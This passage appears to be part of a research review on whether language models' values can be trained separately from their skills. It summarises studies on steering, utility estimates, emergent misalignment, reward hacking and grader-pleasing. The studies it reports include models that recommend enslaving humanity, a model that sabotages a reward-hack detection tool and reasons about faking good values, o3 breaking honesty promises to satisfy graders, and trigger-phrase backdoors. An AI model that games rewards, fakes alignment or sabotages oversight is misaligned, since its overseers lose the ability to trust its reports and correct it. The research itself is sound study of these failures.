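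The influence ran one way, since moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction inside the network, the correlation between its ratings of economic value and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Judging grammar and prices is a capability, and a moral signal was interfering with it. The same overlap appeared in the activations of models that had only been pretrained. Cho and colleagues suspect it comes from the many ways ordinary text uses words like "good".

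However, a model can rate an act as wrong without having a preference against it, so this finding is about models' moral knowledge and only indirectly about their values. Not all models show the confusion either. Large closed models kept morality separate from grammar and price, although in some smaller closed ones it affected estimates of economic value.

### Expecting success and liking an option

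Language models also have something like a value function, a signal of expected success that need not reflect what they favour. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for this signal in Qwen3-8B using 300 invented conversations. In each one, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. If the rule is to include a dash, a player who has worked this out might write "The bus was late – again". The sentence doesn't satisfy the rule until the dash appears, and then success is certain. The team ran the conversations through the model and subtracted the average activations before the word or mark that satisfies the rule from the average activations after it. They call the resulting direction the *value axis*.

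Words late in a paragraph differ from earlier ones in other ways too, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have picked up irrelevant features. The axis still worked for rules that they hadn't used to build it, but that test would share the same flaw. The axis also carried over to quite different work, which is more convincing. On competition maths problems, the activations were further along the axis when the model judged its own answer correct, and they dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering the model up the axis made it backtrack less and write code with fewer comments, while steering it down made it second-guess itself more and write long, rambling comments.

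Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 versions of the model, each to pick one favourite word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The axis scored the favourite highest in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The new preference also affected unrelated work. When asked to use its favourite word in variable names, a model wrote code with fewer comments, which may be a sign of greater confidence.

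But these models now chose their favourite word 88% of the time, so the axis can account for only a small part of the preference. The favourite's score on the axis also rose only when the word appeared in the model's own answer, not when it appeared in the user's list. Raising a listed word's score in the original model didn't make the model choose that word more often.

A second direction did affect choice. The team built it by comparing the paragraph in which the player first satisfied the rule with the next paragraph, written after the player received its first +1. Steering a listed word along this direction made the model choose that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the second direction represents how good a thing is, while the value axis represents how well the model's own answer is going. The effect is small and comes from one small model, but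 it is a reason not to treat every signal called "value" as a preference.

The same caution applies to *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026). Before a model has written anything, a probe can use fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, which the paper calls "value neurons", to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The "dopamine neurons" track how much each paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer, which is a kind of prediction error. One peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. When the team used the dopamine neurons to choose among four possible next steps in maths problems, models got 72% right on average, compared with 66% when the steps were chosen at random.

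Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer to zero cut a model's score on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0%. Its recall of facts hardly changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. This doesn't show that values and reasoning are inseparable, because the neurons predict the model's success rather than hold its values. The damage may also have little to do with predicting success. Xu and colleagues warn that the neurons may overlap with unusually large activations, which a network may need for many purposes. Reasoning also takes more steps than recalling a fact, so it may be easier to disrupt. And the length of the question alone predicted success nearly as well as the value neurons did, with an average score of 0.62 against 0.67 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

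### How valence comes to guide choice

The signals that do affect preference seem to come partly from what models know about people. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which gave them a direction for each one, such as "blissful" or "hostile".

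They then had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and ranked the activities with Elo ratings, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to rank lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction to the model's activations on the words for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen 77% of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points on average. Across 35 emotions, the directions that best predicted preference also changed it most.

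Sofroniew and colleagues found these directions in fiction about other people, where they help the model predict what a frightened or contented character will do next. Steering with them also changes the emotional tone of what the model writes. The same directions are therefore part of how the model represents human feelings and also influence which activities the assistant prefers, which is hard to reconcile with a clean structural separation between values and capabilities.

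*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested whether a state's valence, meaning how good or bad it is, could affect a later choice even if nothing in the text recorded it. The model writes about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and then chooses one to continue in. Berg and Kaiser steered the model along a direction from negative to positive feelings, which they had built from short first-person passages. Steering while the model writes about K7 would make K7 sound gloomy or delightful, so the model might only be reacting to its own words when it chooses. In the crucial version, the model therefore wrote everything without steering, then processed the same text again with steering only during the passages about one zone. A model stores the results of its computations on earlier text, so the steering could change those stored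 results even though every word was the same.

Berg and Kaiser tested seven models with steering switched off when the models chose between zones. Five tended to favour a zone more the more positive the hidden steering had been there. When asked which zone to *avoid*, all five showed the reverse effect. Most models could still repeat word for word what they had written about a zone, so the steering had changed their preferences but left their memory largely intact. Berg and Kaiser compare this to Bechara's double dissociation.

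That would also require an edit that changes what a model registers about a zone without changing its preference. Berg and Kaiser came close to this with directions for indoors versus outdoors, large versus small, and fast versus slow. These tended to shift the models' answers as intended and influenced choice less than valence did. But they still had some influence, and the researchers used different tests to measure memory and the effect of these directions.

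The steering also may not have given the model a preference of its own. Steering the visits changed the model's choice about as much when the text described them as someone else's. It also changed the model's predictions about what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose. The trace seems to work like a belief that the zone is a good place, which anyone could act on.

Berg and Kaiser traced the effect through the training of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The effect was very small after pretraining, larger after SFT, and close to its final size after DPO, while the valence direction hardly changed. Pretraining had therefore already given the model a way to represent good and bad states, and post-training mainly made its choices depend on that representation. If this is typical, developers instill preferences by training the network to act on distinctions it had already learned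 in order to predict text, rather than by adding a new part to a finished world-model.

### A usable handle

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the network has a module that holds preferences and does nothing else. Even the direction that best reveals a preference may be a poor way to change it. Suppose one activation is the sum of how much the model favours a task and how long the task is, and a second activation is the length alone. A probe can read the preference by subtracting the second from the first. But adding the probe's direction to the activations raises the first and lowers the second, which makes the task more attractive and also makes it look shorter. Raising only the first activation would raise the preference alone.

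In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found such a mismatch for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared directions ranging from the plain difference between the average activations for two kinds of text to directions that correct for irrelevant variation, as the subtraction in the example does. They adjusted the steering strength so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the plain difference as the best direction for reading. Gilg and colleagues steered with their probe's own direction, so their control over Gemma's choices may not have come entirely from preference.

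The cases in which steering failed are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Gilg and colleagues could barely steer Qwen-3.5-122B, although their probe predicted its preferences better than Gemma-3-27B's. They suggest this may be because Qwen uses only some of its parts for any given piece of text. They steered Gemma almost perfectly, yet it is one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of hidden valence. The more Berg and Kaiser steered Gemma in a zone, the less it tended to favor that zone, whether the steering was positive or negative. The other model was Qwen3-32B, which showed an effect only when it was asked which zone to avoid. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable signal of preference.

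A network may also have many such signals. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences on the kinds of task used in training, and they claim only that a preference direction exists, not that it is unique. Erasing one direction may therefore leave much of the information in place. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between its moral judgments and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The model could still tell right from wrong fairly well, presumably because it also represented the difference in other ways.

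## Whether learning skills changes what a model prefers

Steering affects a model's preferences only while it is applied, but any changes that training makes to them last. Developers mostly train models to improve skills such as writing code or solving equations, and would like to know whether this also changes what the models prefer. Few researchers have measured one model's preferences before and after it learns a skill. More often, they have compared weak models with strong ones.

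### Weak models and strong models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known comparison of this kind. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which one the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which varies around an average μ with a variance of σ². The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

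P(x over y) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

The function Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a given value, which is 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. If two outcomes have average utilities of 3 and 2 and variances of 1/2 each, the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

A model's choices may not fit this formula, because its preferences might be circular, as people's sometimes are. For example, it might prefer a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Stronger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models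 picked the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

More capable models also had more similar utilities, and they were more averse to gaining power by force and to future changes in their own values. Most models had similar political preferences. Some preferences were ones that no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

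Capability and preferences don't vary independently among the models that companies have built. The two could still be separable in principle, but getting smarter might push a model towards particular values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the correlation comes from pretraining on overlapping text. Post-training could also explain it, because companies usually give their strongest models more post-training, follow similar ideas of what an assistant should be like, and sometimes train on one another's outputs. Stronger models might then share preferences because of their post-training rather than their skills, and comparing models of different sizes can't rule this out.

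A simpler explanation for the fall in cycles is that a weak model may contradict itself because it misunderstands the outcomes, for instance by confusing a 70% chance with a 20% chance. Its answers would become more consistent as its world-model improved, even if training didn't change its values. The test also has no "don't mind" option. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always says "A" is scored as indifferent whether or not it is.

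### Do these preferences do anything?

A language model's choices depend on the kind of text it is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same kind of questions as part of a larger task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of the outcomes mostly stayed the same, but the finer ranking changed. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in two regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question or making the model's answers more random had much less effect.

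In a separate test, the five models compared countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the five, changed its ranking with the task most often, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, did so least often. Greater capability may make a model's preferences more consistent within a context but more variable between contexts. That would make sense if stronger models are better at working out what a Reddit poster would say.

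In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model will work for what it prefers. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. Then they had each model enter a writing competition, with a promise that the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its piece won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

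The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed how much the competition mattered. When the prize money would go to something harmful, the models wrote worse than with no cause and won only 40.5% of comparisons. So they had processed the line about the prize, and its content could affect their work.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other settings. A model trained to do every task properly might still have preferences that don't affect its work, just as a surgeon may care more about her brother than about a stranger and operate equally well on both. But values have to show in an agent's choices across many situations, and so far the utilities inferred from a model's choices mostly predict choices in the situation where researchers measured them.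 Changes in these utilities as models grow are therefore weak evidence about values.

### A lesson in insecure code

Training one model on one narrow task avoids the problems of comparing different models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning hostile to people or to what people want. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. On a wider set of questions, fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o almost never answered like this.

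Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. Their most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same security holes, and its answers to the other questions stayed almost entirely normal. Both versions taught the same skill, but the person writing the code was deceiving someone in the first and helping to teach in the second.

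Betley and colleagues used another control, which ruled out that training on insecure code had merely worn away the model's safety training. They trained a second model to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the insecure-code model, which still usually refused, but it gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The researchers could also hide the effect of insecure-code training by including insecure code only in training examples whose requests contained a certain phrase. The model then seemed normal until someone used that phrase.

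The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Betley's team measured a rate of about 5% on the eight questions for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to about 50%, in GPT-4.1. Perhaps stronger models generalize more broadly from the same training data, though these models also differ in many other ways.

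### Which character would write this?

The usual explanation of emergent misalignment is about personas. To predict how a text continues, a network has to infer what sort of person wrote it. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless in other ways, so the easiest way for training to make the insecure code more likely is to make the network act more like that person in general.

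In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found good evidence that further training can change a model's behaviour by selecting a character it could already play. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activations down into many directions, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. One direction became much more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice or insecure code. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced them. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the first training had built new values from nothing.

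In theory, the training could have taught the model to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why such narrow training has broader effects, using models trained on bad medical advice. They found that, at least in these models, general misalignment was easier to learn than giving bad advice only about medicine. To produce the narrow behaviour, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the model drifted back towards general misalignment. The general solution also fitted the training examples better for the same amount of change to the weights.

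After training on insecure code, GPT-4o still gave mostly acceptable answers, so it is hard to say that the model acquired malicious values. If a person recommended enslaving humanity in one conversation out of five, we would think something was seriously wrong but hesitate to say what he wanted. It seems more accurate to say that training made the model more likely to respond as a malicious persona. When it responds as its default persona, that persona's values may be unchanged.

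### Cheating on tests

Developers don't normally train their models on sabotaged code, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. If a program checks a model's code by running tests, the model may learn to make the tests pass without solving the problem, which is called *reward hacking*. One trick is to make the program exit early with an exit status that means "success".

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what happens when a model learns to reward hack. They told a pretrained model about possible hacks, either in a prompt or by training it on documents describing them. They then trained it by RL on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models and knew to be hackable. At about the point in training when the model learned to hack, its scores on misalignment tests rose sharply,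 although nobody had rewarded misalignment as such. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about faking good values in half of its responses.

The team then added a line to the training prompt that in effect permitted hacking in this task. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment at the end was 75 to 90% lower. As with the code for a security class, the reward and the skill stayed the same, but the behaviour implied something different about whoever did it.

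*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar spread in open models, including the small Olmo-7b. Models that had learned about the hacks from a prompt gave the most extreme answers, but some that had learned from documents were misaligned more often. The result varied with the details of training. Reframing does not fully prevent the problem either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models trained with such prompts still generalised in unwanted ways.

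### Ordinary lessons in mathematics

Training on insecure code or hacked tests teaches a model bad behaviour, but most training is more ordinary. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to describe what ordinary training changes. It distinguishes what a model *can* do when prompted ideally, what it *will* do by default, and *how* reliably it carries out instructions. Default behaviour includes how readily the model refuses, how much it volunteers, and how long-winded and hesitant it is.

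Thede and colleagues trained seven models on legal and medical material and measured how their abilities and default habits changed. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal text scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but its ability to work across languages fell by 16.4% and its verbosity score by 4.3%. Across the models, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest unwanted changes, while direct preference optimization caused smaller ones and sometimes undid part of the damage. So training in a subject can shift a model's default habits even when its knowledge barely changes. But verbosity is hardly a value, and a change in how often a model refuses might reflect either its values or its style of responding.

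RL on mathematics seems to teach less than its effect on test scores suggests. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses an invented arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for numbers. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several steps, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. A solver can work forwards or backwards on either kind. The researchers used SFT to teach small Qwen models one or both of these methods, then used RL to reward correct answers to longer problems. The model that knew only the forwards method levelled off at about 60% correct, and the one that knew only the backwards method at about 50%. RL produced no new method, and the model that knew both reached at least 95% mainly by learning which one suited which problem.

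Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the internal changes in a similar model during mathematics training. Most of the change was in about ten directions late in the network, which largely concerned layout, such as starting a new step or marking the final answer. The model's accuracy, counting only correct answers in the required format, rose from 5% to 17.5%. Adding those directions to the original model raised it to 19.2%. Much longer training did improve the reasoning itself, and accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 40.8%. The team also examined 29 problems that RL had apparently taught a related model to solve. Before RL, that model could already solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

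These two studies measured accuracy and methods, not preferences, so they can't show that the models' values stayed the same. They do show that a model can improve a lot on a test while little else about it changes, which leaves few changes that could have affected its values. But both studies used models with only 1.5 billion weights, and large-scale RL may have different effects.

Training can change behaviour that it doesn't reward. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a model that works in English and eight Indian languages, rewarding it for mathematics, filling in structured forms, office tasks and multiple-choice questions. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 36 points, though about 95% of the gain was associated with a greater tendency to put the final answer in a box, where the grader could find it. Its score for finding answers in a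 passage in an Indian language fell by 19 points, while its score on the same test in English rose. It also did worse on ambiguous questions in a test for social bias, the closest measure to values in the study.

*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of the open model OLMo 3 that differ only in that the second had about three more weeks of RL on tasks with checkable answers. The second version's outputs mention roughly twice as often that it may be in a test. Models that do this also tend to behave more safely. If the second version behaved better on a test of values, the extra training might have improved its values or only its ability to recognise a test.

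### Learning to please the grader

Training by reward could also create a preference for approval from the *grader*, the program or model that scores answers during RL. Højmark and colleagues call a model a *reward-seeker* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker is hard to spot because it behaves like an obedient model as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Similarly, a robot that seeks red doors and one that seeks the ends of corridors take the same route as long as the red door is at the end of the corridor.

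Højmark and colleagues therefore moved the door. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one way of writing a loop in code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and subtracted one rate from the other:

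gap = (rate of style 1 when graders like it and users don't) − (rate of style 1 when users like it and graders don't)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the user's. The documents have to say that graders and users like different things, because a model that learns only what graders like may infer that users like it too. In early trials without this conflict, the team couldn't use the method to tell whom a model was trying to please, even when they had trained it to please someone in particular.

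The team applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In another variant of the test, a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to be honest. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said graders reward finishing, and 24% when they said graders reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

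When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leaders, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little over the same run. This suggests that the late version wasn't just better at using newly learned facts, which would be a gain in capability. RL seems to have made the model care about graders in particular, or at least act as if it did. But the test doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that pleases its grader to get something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Only the first would have acquired a new value in the strict sense.

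Learning to cheat strengthened the tendency. The average gap was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that others had trained to hack its rewards.

This effect doesn't appear in every model trained with RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran the test on Olmo 3 before and after its RL on checkable tasks and did not find the effect. One small replication, done during a training course, can't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that learning mathematics and code by reward must turn a model into a reward-seeker. The effect may be missing because Olmo had too little RL, or too few opportunities to benefit from thinking about its grader.

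### What comes along with success

Population genetics offers a way to predict which traits will spread during RL. Suppose a model answers a problem many times, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below average. A version of the *Price equation*, which biologists use for natural selection, then gives the change in any trait z at each step:

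change in average z = k × Cov(z, r) / σ

Here r is the reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and k depends on how fast the model learns. Cov(z, r) is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward.

Suppose, for example, that half of a model's answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The model boasts in 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The covariance between boasting and reward is then 0.05 and σ is 0.5, so if k is 0.1, one step raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 55% and the share of boastful ones from 50% to 51%. Boasting becomes more common, even though it isn't rewarded itself, because it is correlated with being correct, much as a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

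*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this first in a simulated learner and then tests the equation on small language models. In the simulation, a trait rose if it correlated positively with reward and fell if it correlated negatively, even though the reward never depended on it. A trait that no answer displayed could not change. Raj and colleagues may have found a case in practice. When their model answered the same prompt in both Latin and Indian scripts, the answers in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average, although no reward explicitly depended on script. They call this an association, since the Latin-script answers might have been better in other ways.

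The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to a complete model. A behaviour's frequency after SFT predicted its frequency at the end of training fairly well, but RL could still change it dramatically. The prediction improved when the developers also considered each behaviour's advantage under the reward. Applied to reward itself, the equation predicts that the average rises by kσ at each step, so learning slows as the answers become equally good. With k fitted on a single run, this predicted the gains in 318 others with a correlation of 0.79.

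Variety in training tasks matters because some traits help with only a few tasks and others help with many. If training covers 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps only with spreadsheets gets reinforced in one step out of a hundred, whereas "work out what the grader checks, and do that" can get reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this in a mathematical toy model. With enough variety in the model, reward-seeking can outcompete other traits even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for the pressures that make traits spread. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

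But honestly trying to do what the user meant also works across environments. Where the grader judges well, it earns as much as reward-seeking, and the equation gives neither an advantage. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grader makes mistakes a model can exploit. So the argument from variety predicts that some general strategy will win, and the quality of the grading strongly affects which one.

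Very little of this evidence suggests that learning a skill by itself changes a model's values. GPT-4o could learn to write insecure code without turning malicious, and Anthropic's model could learn to hack without most of the sabotage. The models' values changed because of what the behaviour implied about the agent doing it and, in RL, because certain dispositions happened to earn more reward. The o3 result fits the reward explanation better, since finishing a coding task doesn't imply that an agent is the sort that breaks promises.

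When learning a skill also changes a model's values, a developer can often break the link by rewording a prompt or fixing a test, so skills and values are to that extent separable in training. Separating them is probably easiest in mathematics, where good and bad people would write the same proof. It should be much harder in negotiation or persuasion, where someone willing to mislead the other side may do better. A developer who rewards only results will then select for that willingness along with the skill.

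## Whether values can be trained separately from skills

A model can often learn a skill without changing its values, but developers mostly need the reverse. They want to give a decent character to a network that already knows a good deal of chemistry, grammar and law, without making it worse at any of them. The usual order of training reflects this, with the model gaining most of its knowledge first, in pretraining, and its character afterwards, from far less data.

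Training skills first and values afterwards makes most sense if pretraining produces a capable network with no particular values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) doubt this assumption of a "relatively neutral substrate". *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) calls pretraining largely value-agnostic and criticizes it for this. A network that has learned from so many people is a mixture of personas, and it may be too late to commit it to one set of values by the time developers try.

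### When a model picks up its opinions

Throughout post-training, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) repeatedly asked models the same 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Stating an opinion doesn't amount to holding a value, but opinions are much easier to track.

Researchers ran supervised fine-tuning on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using either WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots, or Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic tasks. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and it reached roughly that level within the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, it gave neutral answers hardly more often than before, but it gave supportive answers 15 points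 more often. These shifts match the stances in the training data, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive.

Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions. The models also picked up political views, which the datasets aren't meant to teach, and these views depended on the examples. Following instructions didn't require either set of views, and the models' scores on standard ability tests did not fall.

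After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on standard sets of better and worse answers, using DPO and two other methods. Opinions mostly changed little, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. In most of the pairs, the better answer differs from the worse one in length or tone but takes the same side, so the team wrote its own pairs, with one answer for and one against. When training favoured the supportive answers, DPO made the small Llama model support immigration 53 points more often. When it favoured the opposing answers, the model moved only part of the way towards them. An RL method with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model hardly changed its opinions in either direction. This stage of training can therefore change a model's opinions, but it usually has little effect with standard data.

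Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar finding in much larger models. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT, and compared them with the released models, which also had other training such as RL. The two groups scored similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at a coding task. The team had not expected this and warns that it may not hold for other models. OpenAI's o3, for example, became more inclined to please its grader over a long RL run. The two findings are compatible, because a test of how often a model misbehaves doesn't show whom it is trying to please.

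Even if a trait comes from SFT data, deleting the examples that display it is often a surprisingly ineffective way to remove the trait, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*. One possible reason is that a trait can also spread through examples that don't visibly display it.

### Giving a model an opinion and taking it back

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data exactly. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree, such as Republicans and Democrats, and built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Each model went through one of five training paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. (GRPO is a form of RL that compares several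 of the model's own answers to the same question.) The team scored each model by

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of its answers that match each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means that it sides with both equally often.

On reworded versions of the training questions, the models generally exaggerated the preference in their training data, so a model whose data favoured one group 70% of the time would side with that group more than 70% of the time. On new questions, the shift was smaller and levelled off once the mixture was more lopsided than about 70 to 30. When the models reasoned before answering, they exaggerated less but still favoured the group with more examples.

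Post-training sometimes changed the models' results on eight tests of ordinary ability, but those results didn't vary systematically with the mixture of opinions. A developer could have chosen a different mixture and got about the same skills, which is fairly direct evidence that opinions and skills can be trained separately.

Removing an opinion was harder than adding one. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then tried to bring each back to 0.5. A second round of SFT could do this for every version when 40 to 60% of the examples came from one side. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones became balanced only when a clear majority of the examples came from the opposing side. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could rebalance certain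 versions. GRPO learns from differences among a model's own answers, so it learns little when a model nearly always gives the same answer.

A model's earlier opinions also affected how firmly it held its current ones. In one test, a prompt told models to disregard their instructions and pick the other group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after the first stage and Democratic after the second switched on 39% of questions, compared with 14% for those that were Democratic after both.

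In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues used their opinionated models as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, and the team trained smaller student models on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion, yet in every combination of teacher, subject and student, the students of teachers with opposite leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers. The teachers wrote free-form answers to the mathematics problems, so the students can't simply have copied a habit of choosing certain options. Students from other model families also picked up the leanings, though the Qwen student picked them up least.

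Training on a teacher's arithmetic answers can therefore pass on the teacher's political opinions, and someone who searched the answers for politics would probably find nothing to delete. The teachers' opinions came through their answers rather than the arithmetic itself, so a program that only checks whether a sum is right has no political opinions to pass on.

### The alignment tax

Researchers have long worried that a model loses some of its skills when it learns to behave well, and they call this loss an *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. The worry has followed the technology. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites one paper called *Mitigating the alignment tax of RLHF*, about models trained on human feedback, and another with the title *Safety tax: Safety alignment makes your large reasoning models less reasonable*. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in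 *SAVeR²*, define the tax for reasoning as

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

If a model's score on a reasoning test falls from 70 to 66, the tax is 4 points, and if it rises to 72, there is no tax.

*Reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are a good place to look for the tax because their main skill is easy to measure. They also often behave worse than ordinary models. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) scored models from 0 to 1 on how safely they answered adversarial questions. On questions about deception, a reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 0.35, and an ordinary Qwen model of the same size and design scored 0.91. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, scored 0.71 with it and 0.90 without. The same weights produced both scores, so the model behaved worse while reasoning but can't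 have permanently lost its good behaviour.

Jia and colleagues then tried to make reasoning models safer with SFT on chains of thought that another model had written. One dataset improved the DeepSeek model's safety by 0.39 and preserved its results on competition mathematics, but lowered its results on graduate-level science. The same dataset improved an IBM model's safety by only 0.02. Two other datasets made the DeepSeek model much worse at reasoning, with little or no gain in safety. RL did better, and in a first comparison on the DeepSeek model it improved both safety and mathematics results.

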